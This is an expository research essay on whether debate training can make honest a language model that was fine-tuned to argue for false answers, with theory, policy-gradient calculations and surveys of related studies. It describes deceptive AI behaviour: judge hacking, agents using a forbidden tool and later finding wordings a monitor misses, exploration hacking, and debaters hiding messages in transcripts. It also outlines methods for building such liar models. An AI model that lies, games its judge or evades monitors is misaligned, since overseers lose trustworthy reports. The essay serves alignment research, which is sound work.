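# Debate training that starts from a model fine-tuned to lie

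## The experiment and the reasons for running it

Debate training is a proposed way to get AI systems to tell the truth about questions that their overseers can't check themselves. Two debaters, usually copies of one language model, argue over an answer in front of a judge, which is a weaker model or a person, and training rewards the debater that convinces the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that a true claim would be easier to defend than a false one, because an opponent can win by exposing a lie. If so, a model trained long enough on this game should end up answering honestly.

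Researchers can test that hope directly by taking a model that argues for falsehoods on purpose, putting it through debate training against an opponent that tells the truth, and checking whether it stops lying. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which a model fine-tuned to lie trains against a separate, honest opponent before a judge. Related experiments each lack part of this design, and the theoretical arguments don't all support the same conclusion. Conclusions pieced together from these sources deserve less confidence than the result of one good run of the experiment would.

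### The training methods, on one question

The example here is a multiple-choice question: which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, (A) vitamin A, (B) vitamin B12, (C) vitamin C or (D) vitamin D? Almost any current language model picks C when asked directly.

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model by giving it texts to imitate. A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, and fine-tuning adjusts them to make the example texts more probable. A developer can supply well-argued texts that attribute scurvy to a lack of vitamin C, or equally to a lack of vitamin D. To defend vitamin D, the developer could write that sailors spent months on poor rations, that vitamin D keeps bones and teeth sound, and that loose teeth and aching limbs are signs of scurvy, so the sailors must have lacked vitamin D. A model that imitates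 enough passages like this will habitually argue for false answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own instead of imitating examples. Each answer gets a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. For the scurvy question, an answer key could supply the reward, 1 for C and 0 for anything else. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers have another model or a person judge the answers, and judges make mistakes. If the judge gives D full marks because the passage about sailors reads well, the algorithm makes that passage more probable, just as it would a true one. Gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

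Debate training adds an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the marking. One debater, the proposer, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the other, the critic, writes a short critique of it. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is right. The judge stays fixed throughout training. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so six votes for the proposer give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. On the scurvy question, a proposer might defend D, and a critic might reply that lemon juice cured scurvy and that lemons contain no vitamin D. If the judge follows the exchange, it votes against D, and training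 shifts the proposer's weights away from that argument.

Prover–verifier games descend from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. In a good proof system, the verifier accepts true claims from a prover that argues properly (completeness) and almost never accepts false claims from any prover, however devious (soundness). In machine learning, these games have mainly been used to train models to produce outputs that are easier to check, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which credits Kirchner and colleagues (2024) with the finding that time-constrained human raters benefit too. In the variant from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model plays two roles with equal probability. In the faithful role, it writes a convincing case for the answer a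 separate solver has produced. In the sneaky role, it is given the true answer so that it can avoid it, and writes a convincing case for an incorrect one. A verifier learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the scurvy example, the faithful prover would argue for C and the sneaky prover for D, and the verifier would learn from the answer key to reject D. Unlike the usual judge in a debate, the verifier improves during training, and the provers don't answer each other's arguments.

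### Two stages and three outcomes

The first step in the experiment is to make a liar model. A developer collects questions that a model answers correctly when asked directly, then fine-tunes the model on persuasive arguments for wrong answers to questions of that kind. The developer must then check that the model argues for the wrong answer, D, in a debate but still picks the correct answer, C, when asked a plain question with nothing at stake.

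In the second stage, the liar model becomes the proposer in debate training. Its opponent is an honest critic that argues only for what it takes to be true, and the judge is weaker than both. In the prover–verifier form of the experiment, the liar model is the prover and a learning verifier replaces the judge. The critic has to be a separate model because if both debaters shared one set of weights, as in the DeepMind version, the critic would start out as a liar too.

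Debate training doesn't ordinarily provide an honest critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post that shares the title *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. This experiment requires an honest critic to give debate a fair chance. If the liar model still lies against an honest critic, bluffing or collusion by the critic can't be the reason.

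The proposer must also be free to choose its answer. Some earlier debate studies assigned each debater a side, and a model assigned to defend D can only learn to defend D better, whatever the game rewards. In a free-choice debate, it can switch from D to C.

Three things can then happen:

- The model becomes honest. It picks C and defends it, in debates and also when it answers alone.
- It becomes a better liar. It still picks D, but its case now anticipates the lemon juice (the sailors took cod liver oil with it, perhaps), and the judge accepts the false answer more often.
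- It stays as it was. It picks D about as often as before, and the judge believes it about as often.

The reward alone doesn't show whether the model has become honest or better at lying, since the judge's approval rises in both cases. Experimenters also have to count how many of the model's answers are true and, separately, how often the judge accepts the false ones. If the model doesn't change, the reason could be that the game doesn't favour honesty, that the run was too short, or that the model never tried C, which left the algorithm no true answer to strengthen. The result could also differ by subject, with a model becoming honest about geography but still lying about medicine.

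The length of the run also matters, because stopping early can make a model seem to be growing more honest when its deception would later increase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained agents under a fixed monitor that penalised deception. The deception rate fell at first, then climbed sharply as the agents found wordings that the monitor missed.

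### False answers that are not lies

A model is inaccurate if it answers D because it mixes up two vitamins, and dishonest if it answers D even though it can pick out C when asked plainly. Debate training could raise the share of correct answers without making the model more honest, for example by teaching it some nutrition. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, acknowledges in a post on its research agenda that debate currently targets correctness rather than honesty, and writes that honesty is intuitively necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

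One way to separate lies from mistakes is to establish what a model knows before scoring what it says. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this on a benchmark of 112 customer-service cases, 64 of which involve a customer who is owed something, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the model is asked a neutral question about what the customer is owed, with no customer present and no business incentive. The conversation counts towards the model's deception rate only if it answers correctly. A control condition without conflicting incentives measures how many false claims the model makes anyway. The results also give a reason to count lies told separately from lies believed. Fine-tuning that graded models for deception made their lies more successful in the control conversations but did not significantly change how often they lied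 under incentive.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues ran the experiments closest to this one, and used a similar safeguard in one of them. They kept only questions that their model could answer correctly when asked directly, and tested each question once.

This sort of check is necessary but not sufficient. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows the fact. A harder problem is that heavy fine-tuning on false answers may damage the ability it is supposed to leave intact. If the model always says D to everyone, it may be lying or it may have lost the fact, and its answers alone aren't enough to tell which. The developer therefore has to test the model's knowledge again after the fine-tuning, preferably with several wordings of each question.

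### Why start from a liar

Most debate experiments start from a model already trained to be helpful and truthful. If such a model answers truthfully both before and after debate training, the training may have kept it honest or may have had no effect. Kenton and colleagues started from a model that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy in mathematics rose during debate training, but a model can get better at mathematics without having been dishonest to begin with. They also instructed debaters to mislead, but they call this a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misalignment to future work.

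Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a footnote that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and they assume that debate training starts from systems not so misaligned that they collude. They see the main use of debate as catching mistakes in the reward during training, before those mistakes lead to wider misbehaviour. The liar experiment therefore arguably tests debate on a job its developers don't claim it can do. If the model kept lying, debate might still be useful for keeping a well-behaved model well-behaved. But it's worth knowing what debate training does when the assumption is false, because a developer who relies on a sound starting point needs some way to verify it, and a model that deceives well is the kind that passes a careless inspection.

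Another argument is that the starting point shouldn't matter much. If the rules of the game determine where training ends up, enough reinforcement learning will remove the model's initial habits, and a model that started as a liar will end up behaving the same way as one that started out truthful. This may be right for long runs, but an experiment that starts only from truthful models can't test it.

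The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general case for such tests. It proposes that researchers create deliberately misaligned systems, called model organisms after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, and see whether alignment methods can train the misbehaviour away. The agenda lists several ways to make them, including hostile prompts, direct interference with a model's internal activations, reinforcement learning and poisoned training data, and it recommends testing methods against as diverse a set as possible. It separately calls for empirical work on debate and on prover–verifier games. It explicitly raises the question of whether training can undo a misaligned start, but in connection with a different method, consistency training, which rewards a model for answers that fit together.

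The institute's alignment team has also sketched a procedure for testing alignment methods. A red team uses whatever training data and methods it likes, within a limit on computing power, to give a model misaligned goals. Trainers who don't know what the red team did then apply the alignment method to that model, and the score is how much of the induced behaviour remains. Blinding the trainers is a strength because, if they knew that the model had been trained to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, they could pick debates that target that fault. The simple form of the liar experiment doesn't blind the trainers, so a success in it would be weaker evidence than a success under the institute's rules.

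UK AISI puts honesty first because a deceptive system can hide safety-relevant information, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a proposed action might cause harm. It also considers honesty relatively easy to define precisely and, in some cases, to verify. The institute has outlined a safety case for debate, which is a structured argument that the trained system is trustworthy. That argument relies partly on evidence that training taught the system to play the debate game well.

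A model fine-tuned to lie may not resemble one that learned to lie without being made to. *Three types of model organism*, a short forum post, distinguishes worst-case organisms, which make a problem as hard as possible to stress a safety technique, from natural ones, which show a failure emerging in realistic training, and constructed ones, in which researchers install the behaviour intentionally. A liar model is constructed, and perhaps also worst-case if its makers work hard enough at it, so it can't show how likely ordinary training is to produce liars. It may also be too easy a test, because habits instilled by fine-tuning are often shallow and some disappear under unrelated later training. If the scurvy liar became honest after a thousand debates, a thousand rounds of writing recipes might have had the same effect. Only a control run, identical except for the part under test, could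 rule that out.

### The nearest experiments

Among debate studies, the closest to this experiment is by Brown and colleagues. They ran debate training from a model they had fine-tuned to give convincing wrong answers to every question in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and let the debaters change their answers as they went. However, both debaters shared the same weights, so there was no separate honest opponent. In a simpler experiment, the same researchers separated the liar from its critic but trained only the critic, keeping the liar frozen. That experiment measures whether a critic learns to catch lies, but does not measure whether a liar stops telling them.

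The work of Li and colleagues is the closest case of a deceptive model training against a separate, learning adversary. Their agents answered questions using a search tool, but could also use a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, used the forbidden tool in 0.2% of test cases before any training and in 99.7% after reinforcement learning for task success. They then trained this model against a monitor that read the whole record of its actions and learned to expose deception. A fixed verifier checked the monitor's accusations and turned the valid ones into penalties. Use of the forbidden tool fell to 0.0%, and the model answered correctly without it in 38.2% of cases, up from 15.8% before any training. With a monitor that didn't learn, use of the forbidden tool was 48.0%.

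These numbers are encouraging evidence that an adversary can train a fault away, at least when the adversary learns too. But the setting is more favourable than a debate, because the monitor makes accusations rather than defending a rival answer, and the verifier can check each accusation against a record of what the agent did. The fault is also different. These agents learned a forbidden shortcut because it was rewarded, whereas the liar model was trained to argue for falsehoods. When the liar model argues that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin D, the judge has no record of actions to check the claim against and must rely on the two debaters' arguments and its own knowledge.

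## What the reward teaches a liar, in theory

The hope that debate training could make a liar honest comes from an argument about equilibrium. Two players are in a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium.

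An opponent can expose a lie even when the judge can't work out the answer. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000 (there are 168), and the judge has no time to count. The opponent asks for separate counts below and above 500. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, so the opponent picks it and asks the debater to split it again. After about ten splits, the two sides disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

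Few questions outside mathematics split so neatly. A judge may already believe the false answer, and a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues raise both worries and treat their central claim as something to test. In a small test with handwritten digits, one search program argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and the honest side won 88.9% of the time. They reason that if the honest side beats every liar, "an agent trained to optimal play would become honest". The optimal-play condition matters a great deal when the agent starts out as a liar.

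The reward for honesty also depends on the debate format. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters state an answer, and they may state the same one. If the honest opponent says that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C and the former liar now agrees, two equally good debaters each win about half the time. A lie that beats the honest opponent in 60% of debates would then earn more reward than the truth. If one debater instead proposes an answer and the other critiques it, an honest critic finds nothing to attack when the proposer picks vitamin C. A true answer can then win far more than half the time, and the same lie may earn less reward than the truth.

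### What a safety case needs from training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on the equilibrium argument. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They require two things of the debate protocol. The honesty requirement is that, at the global equilibrium, no dishonest answer would earn either debater a higher reward. The efficiency requirement is that this still holds for debaters with realistic limits on computation, so that training can actually reach the equilibrium. (By honesty they mean giving correct answers, which is a stricter standard than not lying, because a sincere mistake also fails it.)

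The developer then has four claims to defend:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
- That error rate is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

Starting from a liar makes it harder to support the claim that training has reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues accept diminishing returns from training as evidence that a run has settled into a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater. But a model that has settled on a very good lie also shows diminishing returns. To rule that out, the developer must show that the local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this part of their sketch. They list the possibility that training gets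 stuck in a local minimum, and write that they have no good evidence against it.

They guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They don't yet know how to guarantee that this won't happen, and they call this a major gap. A liar model could produce the same failure without any such plan, because fine-tuning has made its true answers too rare. One of their suggested checks, holding the proposer fixed while continuing to train the critic, would be useful here. If the proposer's reward then drops sharply, its strategy was winning only because the critic hadn't yet found the reply.

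Proofs about newer protocols also assume that training succeeds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyzes a game in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator assigns each a probability. It proves that the prover gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error, under three conditions. The conclusion must not depend heavily on a small part of the evidence, the debaters must only make claims whose truth they know, and training must converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other makes the best reply. A developer could then tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had succeeded. That might expose a model stuck in lying, though presumably only if the estimator had learned to play well by then.

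An equilibrium result compares finished strategies, but a training run starts from one model and changes it in small steps, each of which favours whatever currently wins more often than average. Irving and colleagues write that they know of no theory on which self-play should reliably converge to optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because neither meets any, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. A steady win rate doesn't prove that the cycling has stopped, because both players can keep changing their strategies while the rate stays level, as Kenton and colleagues point out.

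Irving and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why debate might be safe. The agents might stay honest throughout training, or debate might correct large lapses when they happen. They write that safety probably won't survive a large disturbance if it depends only on the agents staying honest. Starting from a model fine-tuned to lie is such a disturbance, so it directly tests whether debate can correct one.

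### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even when training reaches equilibrium, a debater can keep winning with correct answers while using the transcript to pass on a hidden message. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove this in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They study a debate about the outcome of a long computation with *T* steps, some of which may depend on human judgement. At each step, debater A reports the probability that the next bit is 1. An honest debater B makes its own estimate and stops the debate if A's report seems too far from it, and the judge then checks that step. A's hidden message *Q* is either +1 or −1, and A shifts every report by a small amount Δ in the direction of *Q*.

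If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs 1. The constant *d* is larger when the computation is more sensitive to small changes in the judgements it uses. Larger shifts lower the limit on A's chance of winning. The information that the judge's record carries about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the record reveals most of the message. Holland and colleagues prove that letting B challenge a consistent lean over the last *W* steps is a partial remedy. An unbiased A still wins at least three times in five, and an A whose shift is at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins at most once in 150.

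In the least sensitive case that the theorems cover, *d* is 150, so Δ must stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The proof therefore guarantees a substantial leak in very long computations, but not in a debate of a dozen turns. It also concerns strategies and doesn't address how training might produce them.

Many true arguments can support the same verdict, and a reward based on the verdict treats them all the same. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. A former liar could likewise defend vitamin C using only true statements, selected to make supplements look better than fruit. Debate training might stop the model from giving false answers without changing its habit of choosing slanted evidence.

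### The push on each strategy

A small model of training shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that a proposer faces one question and has three strategies: it can give the honest answer (vitamin C), tell a crude lie (vitamin D, with the story about the sailors' teeth) or tell a subtle lie (vitamin D again, with a ready explanation for why lemon juice worked). Strategy *i* has a weight θᵢ, and the model chooses it with probability

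pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ).

This rule, the softmax, turns any set of weights into probabilities that add up to 1. If strategy *i* wins a share rᵢ of its debates, the average reward is J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Policy-gradient training, the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, changes each weight in proportion to how much J would change if that weight increased slightly.

A slight increase in θᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying each change by the matching reward and adding up gives

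∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

So the push on a strategy is its current probability times the amount by which it beats the average. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula to analyze a single repeated choice. A strategy with a high win rate gets almost no push if the model almost never uses it.

The table gives invented but plausible numbers for a liar that has just left fine-tuning. Its average reward is 0.286.

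| Strategy | Starting probability | Win rate | First push on its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.01 | 0.80 | +0.0051 |
| Crude lie | 0.79 | 0.20 | −0.0679 |
| Subtle lie | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.0628 |

Honesty is by far the best strategy here, but the first update raises the weight of the subtle lie about twelve times as much as the weight of the honest answer. The subtle lie's probability rises by about 45 times as much as the honest answer's. This is because the model tells subtle lies twenty times as often as it tells the truth, so most of the successes that training reinforces are lies.

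### Better lies first, honesty later

What happens next depends partly on the training algorithm. The most favourable case for honesty is the natural gradient, which rescales each step so that rare strategies don't learn more slowly merely because they are rare. Each probability then changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J). This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population, and with fixed win rates it has an exact solution:

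pᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(0) × exp(rᵢt).

The ratio of honest answers to subtle lies starts at 0.01/0.20, or one to twenty. It grows as exp(0.2t), where t is the step size multiplied by the number of updates, because the win rates differ by 0.2. The ratio reaches one to one when t = ln(20)/0.2, or about 15, which would take 150 updates with a step size of 0.1.

| Time | Honest answer | Crude lie | Subtle lie | Average reward | Debates won with a false answer |
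|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 79% | 20% | 0.29 | 28% |
| 5 | 8% | 32% | 60% | 0.49 | 42% |
| 10 | 26% | 5% | 69% | 0.63 | 43% |
| 15 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 0.70 | 30% |
| 20 | 73% | under 1% | 27% | 0.75 | 16% |
| 30 | 95% | under 1% | 5% | 0.79 | 3% |

An experimenter could draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment depending on when they stopped it. At time 10, they would find that the judge accepted a false answer in 43% of debates, up from 28%, and might conclude that debate training makes better liars. By time 30 the model would be honest, and they would conclude the opposite. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show which phase the run is in.

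A modest change in the judge reverses the long-run result. If the subtle lie wins 85% of its debates and honesty wins 80%, the ratio of honest answers to subtle lies shrinks from the start, and honest answers are never the most common. Their share still rises at first, from 1% to about 3% at around time 6, because honesty does much better than the crude lies that dominate the early mix. It then falls towards zero, so an early rise in honesty is, by itself, weak evidence of the long-run result.

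Real win rates also change as the debaters learn. If the critic learned to answer the subtle lie, so that the lie won only 40% of debates, honesty would catch up after about 7.5 units of time instead of 15. But the proposer might equally find an even subtler lie.

The ordinary policy gradient, without the rescaling, is much slower. If the push formula is applied repeatedly to the same example, the honest answer's probability rises briefly to 1.3% and then falls below 0.3%, while the subtle lie's climbs above 99%. The honest answer's probability falls even though its weight keeps rising, because the subtle lie's weight rises much faster. The honest answer eventually recovers, but it takes roughly 2,000 units of time to catch up with the subtle lie, more than a hundred times as long as under the natural gradient.

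Mei and colleagues explain both the recovery and the delay. They prove that with exact gradients and fixed rewards, softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best option from any starting point. After *t* updates of a suitable size, the shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where *c* is the lowest probability the best option has during training. If *c* is a little under 0.003, as in the example, the bound is uninformative for the first 100,000 updates, although actual progress is faster. In their illustration, three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A run that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 came close to the best option within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the run stayed near the second-best option for more than 7,000 updates.

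Mei and Osband's later theoretical paper, *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), describes the trap in more detail. They show that escaping near-total commitment to an inferior option can take exponentially long, and that training can at first make the best option less likely. They propose a modified gradient that gives more weight to surprising successes, and prove that for simple choices the escape time then grows only with the logarithm of the initial imbalance. If that carried over to language models, it would help a liar whose rare honest answers win.

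The problem is worse when decisions come in sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a chain of decisions in which the weight on the best action keeps dropping until training has made enough progress elsewhere in the chain. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) includes a test with four decisions in a row and four actions at each. The best action began with a probability of about 7% at every decision, so the model would choose it all four times in only one of about 42,000 attempts. Training stalled for about seven million iterations before progress resumed. A debate can have the same structure if honesty is rewarded only when the proposer picks the true answer and then defends it well over several turns. A liar that gives the true answer, vitamin C, but argues for it badly may lose, and training would then make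 it less likely to give that answer again.

### The pull of the starting model

Developers usually add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, to stop a model from drifting into strange language while it chases reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Training then maximises

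Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − β Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/pᵢ(0)).

At the maximum, no shift of probability from one strategy to another can raise this total, so rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/pᵢ(0)) must be equal for all three strategies. That gives

pᵢ ∝ pᵢ(0) × exp(rᵢ/β).

This is the replicator solution with 1/β in place of time. The penalty effectively stops the run at time 1/β, no matter how many more updates the developer runs. With β = 0.1, the model ends in the state that the table shows for time 10, with 69% subtle lies and 26% honest answers. With β = 0.05, it ends in the state for time 20, with 73% honest answers. Honest answers overtake subtle lies when β falls below 0.2/ln(20), or about 0.067, so a setting that developers often treat as a technical detail can decide whether the finished model mostly lies.

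In the liar experiment, the reference model for the penalty is ordinarily the liar. If an experimenter instead measured the distance from the original, truthful model, the penalty would itself pull the liar back towards honesty, and some of the improvement would not come from the debate.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over many options, and the optimum doesn't depend on the starting probabilities. Mei and colleagues prove that the bonus also makes convergence much faster. In the three-strategy example, a bonus of strength 0.1 brings the honest answer to a probability of 88%, whatever the starting probabilities. But all three options in that example are sensible, while most possible texts are gibberish, so a bonus strong enough to erase the liar's habits might well make the model lose its fluency too.

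### Rare honest answers in small samples

The formulas so far use the true average over everything the model might do, but actual training uses only samples. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If the liar answers honestly 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, chance of including at least one honest answer. The other 92.3% of groups contain only lies, so the update can only favour some lies over others. Once subtle lies outnumber crude ones, such an update also makes the honest answer slightly less likely, because the subtle lie gains probability at the expense of every other answer.

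Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the expected push for a choice between two verdicts, one honest and one not. In a group of *n* samples, it is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (difference in expected reward),

where *h* is the probability of the honest verdict. The middle term is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and 0.0099 when it is honest 1% of the time, so the same difference in reward produces about 25 times less push at the liar's end.

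One per cent may be too high a starting probability of honest answers for a model that has imitated thousands of false arguments. If the probability is one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight answers will contain an honest one. Under the idealised replicator equation, the time for honesty to catch up with the subtle lie would rise only from 15 to 61. Thorough fine-tuning therefore hinders honesty much more in sampled training than in the idealised theory.

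Bottman and Oblomkov also trained small language models with groups of eight, but without debate. In their main task, the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. It gets a fixed reward for saying that the conclusion follows, without having to prove it and even when the claim is false. It gets a larger reward for saying that the conclusion doesn't follow, but only if it supplies a supporting list that passes a check. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the model can therefore bluff for a certain reward or attempt an honest answer that may fail the check.

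When the average reward for an honest attempt started at 95% of the bluff's, all four runs first moved towards bluffing, with honest verdicts falling to between 6% and 48%. They then recovered because practice had made the models' lists more reliable, and after 160 steps 68% to 85% of verdicts were honest. In a control condition, the reward for an honest verdict was random, with the same average at the start, so more reliable lists did not increase it. All four of those runs collapsed into bluffing. When the honest attempt's average reward started at 80% of the bluff's, the checked runs also collapsed, apparently for good.

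These results suggest that win rates can change during training, whereas the three-strategy example holds them fixed. A liar may be out of practice at honest argument, so its honest answers could win more often as it tries them. That would help only if it tried them often enough to improve before the better-rewarded lies replaced them. The models in this task started out almost entirely honest, which gave honesty an advantage it would not have in a liar model. Practice may also improve the subtle lie, whereas the bluff in this task earned the same reward however well the model argued.

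In the same experiments, training on some questions also changed behaviour on others, an effect the three-strategy example leaves out. In one version, the model had to say whether a computer program was correct or contained a bug. When trained only on buggy programs, it soon found most of the bugs, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy, because it had learned that this verdict was rewarded. A liar trained on too narrow a set of questions could likewise stop giving false answers by learning a rule unrelated to truth, such as never choosing the last option.

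### Why the debater must choose its own answer

All of this assumes that the proposer can switch answers. Let *q* be the probability that the model picks the true answer when it is free to choose. Let W_T be its win rate when it defends a true answer and W_F its win rate when it defends a false one. In a free-choice debate, the average reward is

J = qW_T + (1 − q)W_F,

and the push on the weight behind the choice is q(1 − q)(W_T − W_F). For the liar in the example, this is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.80 − 0.28), or about 0.0051, the same small push towards honesty as in the first table.

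In an assigned-side debate, the experimenter picks the side, perhaps by tossing a coin. The average reward is then

J = ½W_T + ½W_F.

This formula doesn't contain *q*, so the gradient towards choosing the true answer is exactly zero, even if true answers win every debate. Training can still raise W_T and W_F. The reward also discourages candour, because a model assigned to vitamin D loses if it admits that the answer is vitamin C.

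The model's habits when it answers freely could still shift, because the same weights produce its choices and its arguments, but the reward doesn't push them in any particular direction. Irving and colleagues are optimistic about debate partly because both debaters choose what to argue for, so neither is forced to lie. They did assign sides in their test with digits, but that was to find out which side had the advantage, and the search programs weren't learning what to claim.

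### Whether the start washes out

The theory is relevant to the argument that enough training will remove the effect of starting from a model fine-tuned to lie. In a more cautious version of that argument, the rules of the game determine which outcomes are possible, and the starting model affects which of them a training run reaches and how soon.

The convergence theorem of Mei and colleagues supports the stronger version in the simplest case. If honesty is the best strategy, win rates are fixed, gradients are exact and there is no KL penalty, even a thorough liar eventually becomes honest. The replicator solution is also encouraging. The waiting time grows with the logarithm of the honest answer's initial rarity, so making that answer a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount of time.

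Practical training departs from each of those conditions. With a KL penalty, the starting model permanently influences the result. The model may never sample the honest answer during a run. When both debaters learn, training may cycle instead of converging. And if a subtle lie wins the judge's verdict more often than the truth does, training may completely erase the starting model's influence and still produce a model that lies better than before.

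Bottman and Oblomkov compared different starting models under the same reward. Three runs started from a model that had already been trained with a reward for checked answers only, and they ended 78% to 82% honest. Three others started from the same model without that extra training and ended 20% to 47% honest, although both versions had begun about equally honest. Honesty in the second group was still rising slowly when training stopped at 160 steps, so more training might have closed the gap. Models that had collapsed further showed no such recovery.

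It therefore seems plausible that debate training would wash out the lying if the model still sometimes tells the truth and the truth wins more debates than the best available lie. This seems much less likely if fine-tuning has almost eliminated honest answers. An experimenter can estimate which case applies before training by sampling the model many times on each question to see how often it answers truthfully, and by having the judge decide debates in which the model defends each answer.

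## Training a model to argue for false answers

A liar model must habitually choose false answers when it is free to choose, and it must be able to convince a judge that they are true. The more often it chooses false answers, the less often debate training has an honest answer to reinforce. Its skill at convincing the judge determines how much it would gain by switching to the truth. Training debaters on assigned sides, the method researchers have measured most thoroughly, builds this skill without directly rewarding the choice of false answers.

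### Four ways to make a liar

The easiest way to make a model argue for false answers is to instruct it to. In their test with misleading debaters, Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to defend the proposer's solution if it was wrong and to invent a flaw if it was right. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model stops lying once the prompt is gone, and debate training has no learned habit to remove. The instruction also backfires when the critic misjudges the solution. For example, a critic that mistakes a wrong solution for a right one will attack it and accidentally push the judge towards the correct verdict.

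Supervised fine-tuning can give a model a lasting habit of arguing for false answers, but only if the model has to produce the false choice itself. If the prompt contains only the scurvy question, and the target text names vitamin D and then argues for it, the model learns both to choose a false answer and to defend it. If the prompt already includes an instruction to defend vitamin D, the model learns only to defend an answer it is given. Transcripts of assigned-side debates include such an instruction, so a developer who wants to reuse them must delete it from the prompt and keep only the speeches for wrong answers.

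Imitation also limits how well a model can argue, because the model copies arguments that others have written. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates between people. The fine-tuned model became more persuasive but still ranked below Claude 2.0, which had no such training.

Preference training takes two texts written for the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In an assigned-side debate, both speeches in a pair defend the same answer. If a debater is told to defend the false answer, vitamin D, training favours the more convincing of two speeches for vitamin D. It never compares a speech for vitamin D with one for vitamin C, so it doesn't directly influence which answer the model would choose for itself.

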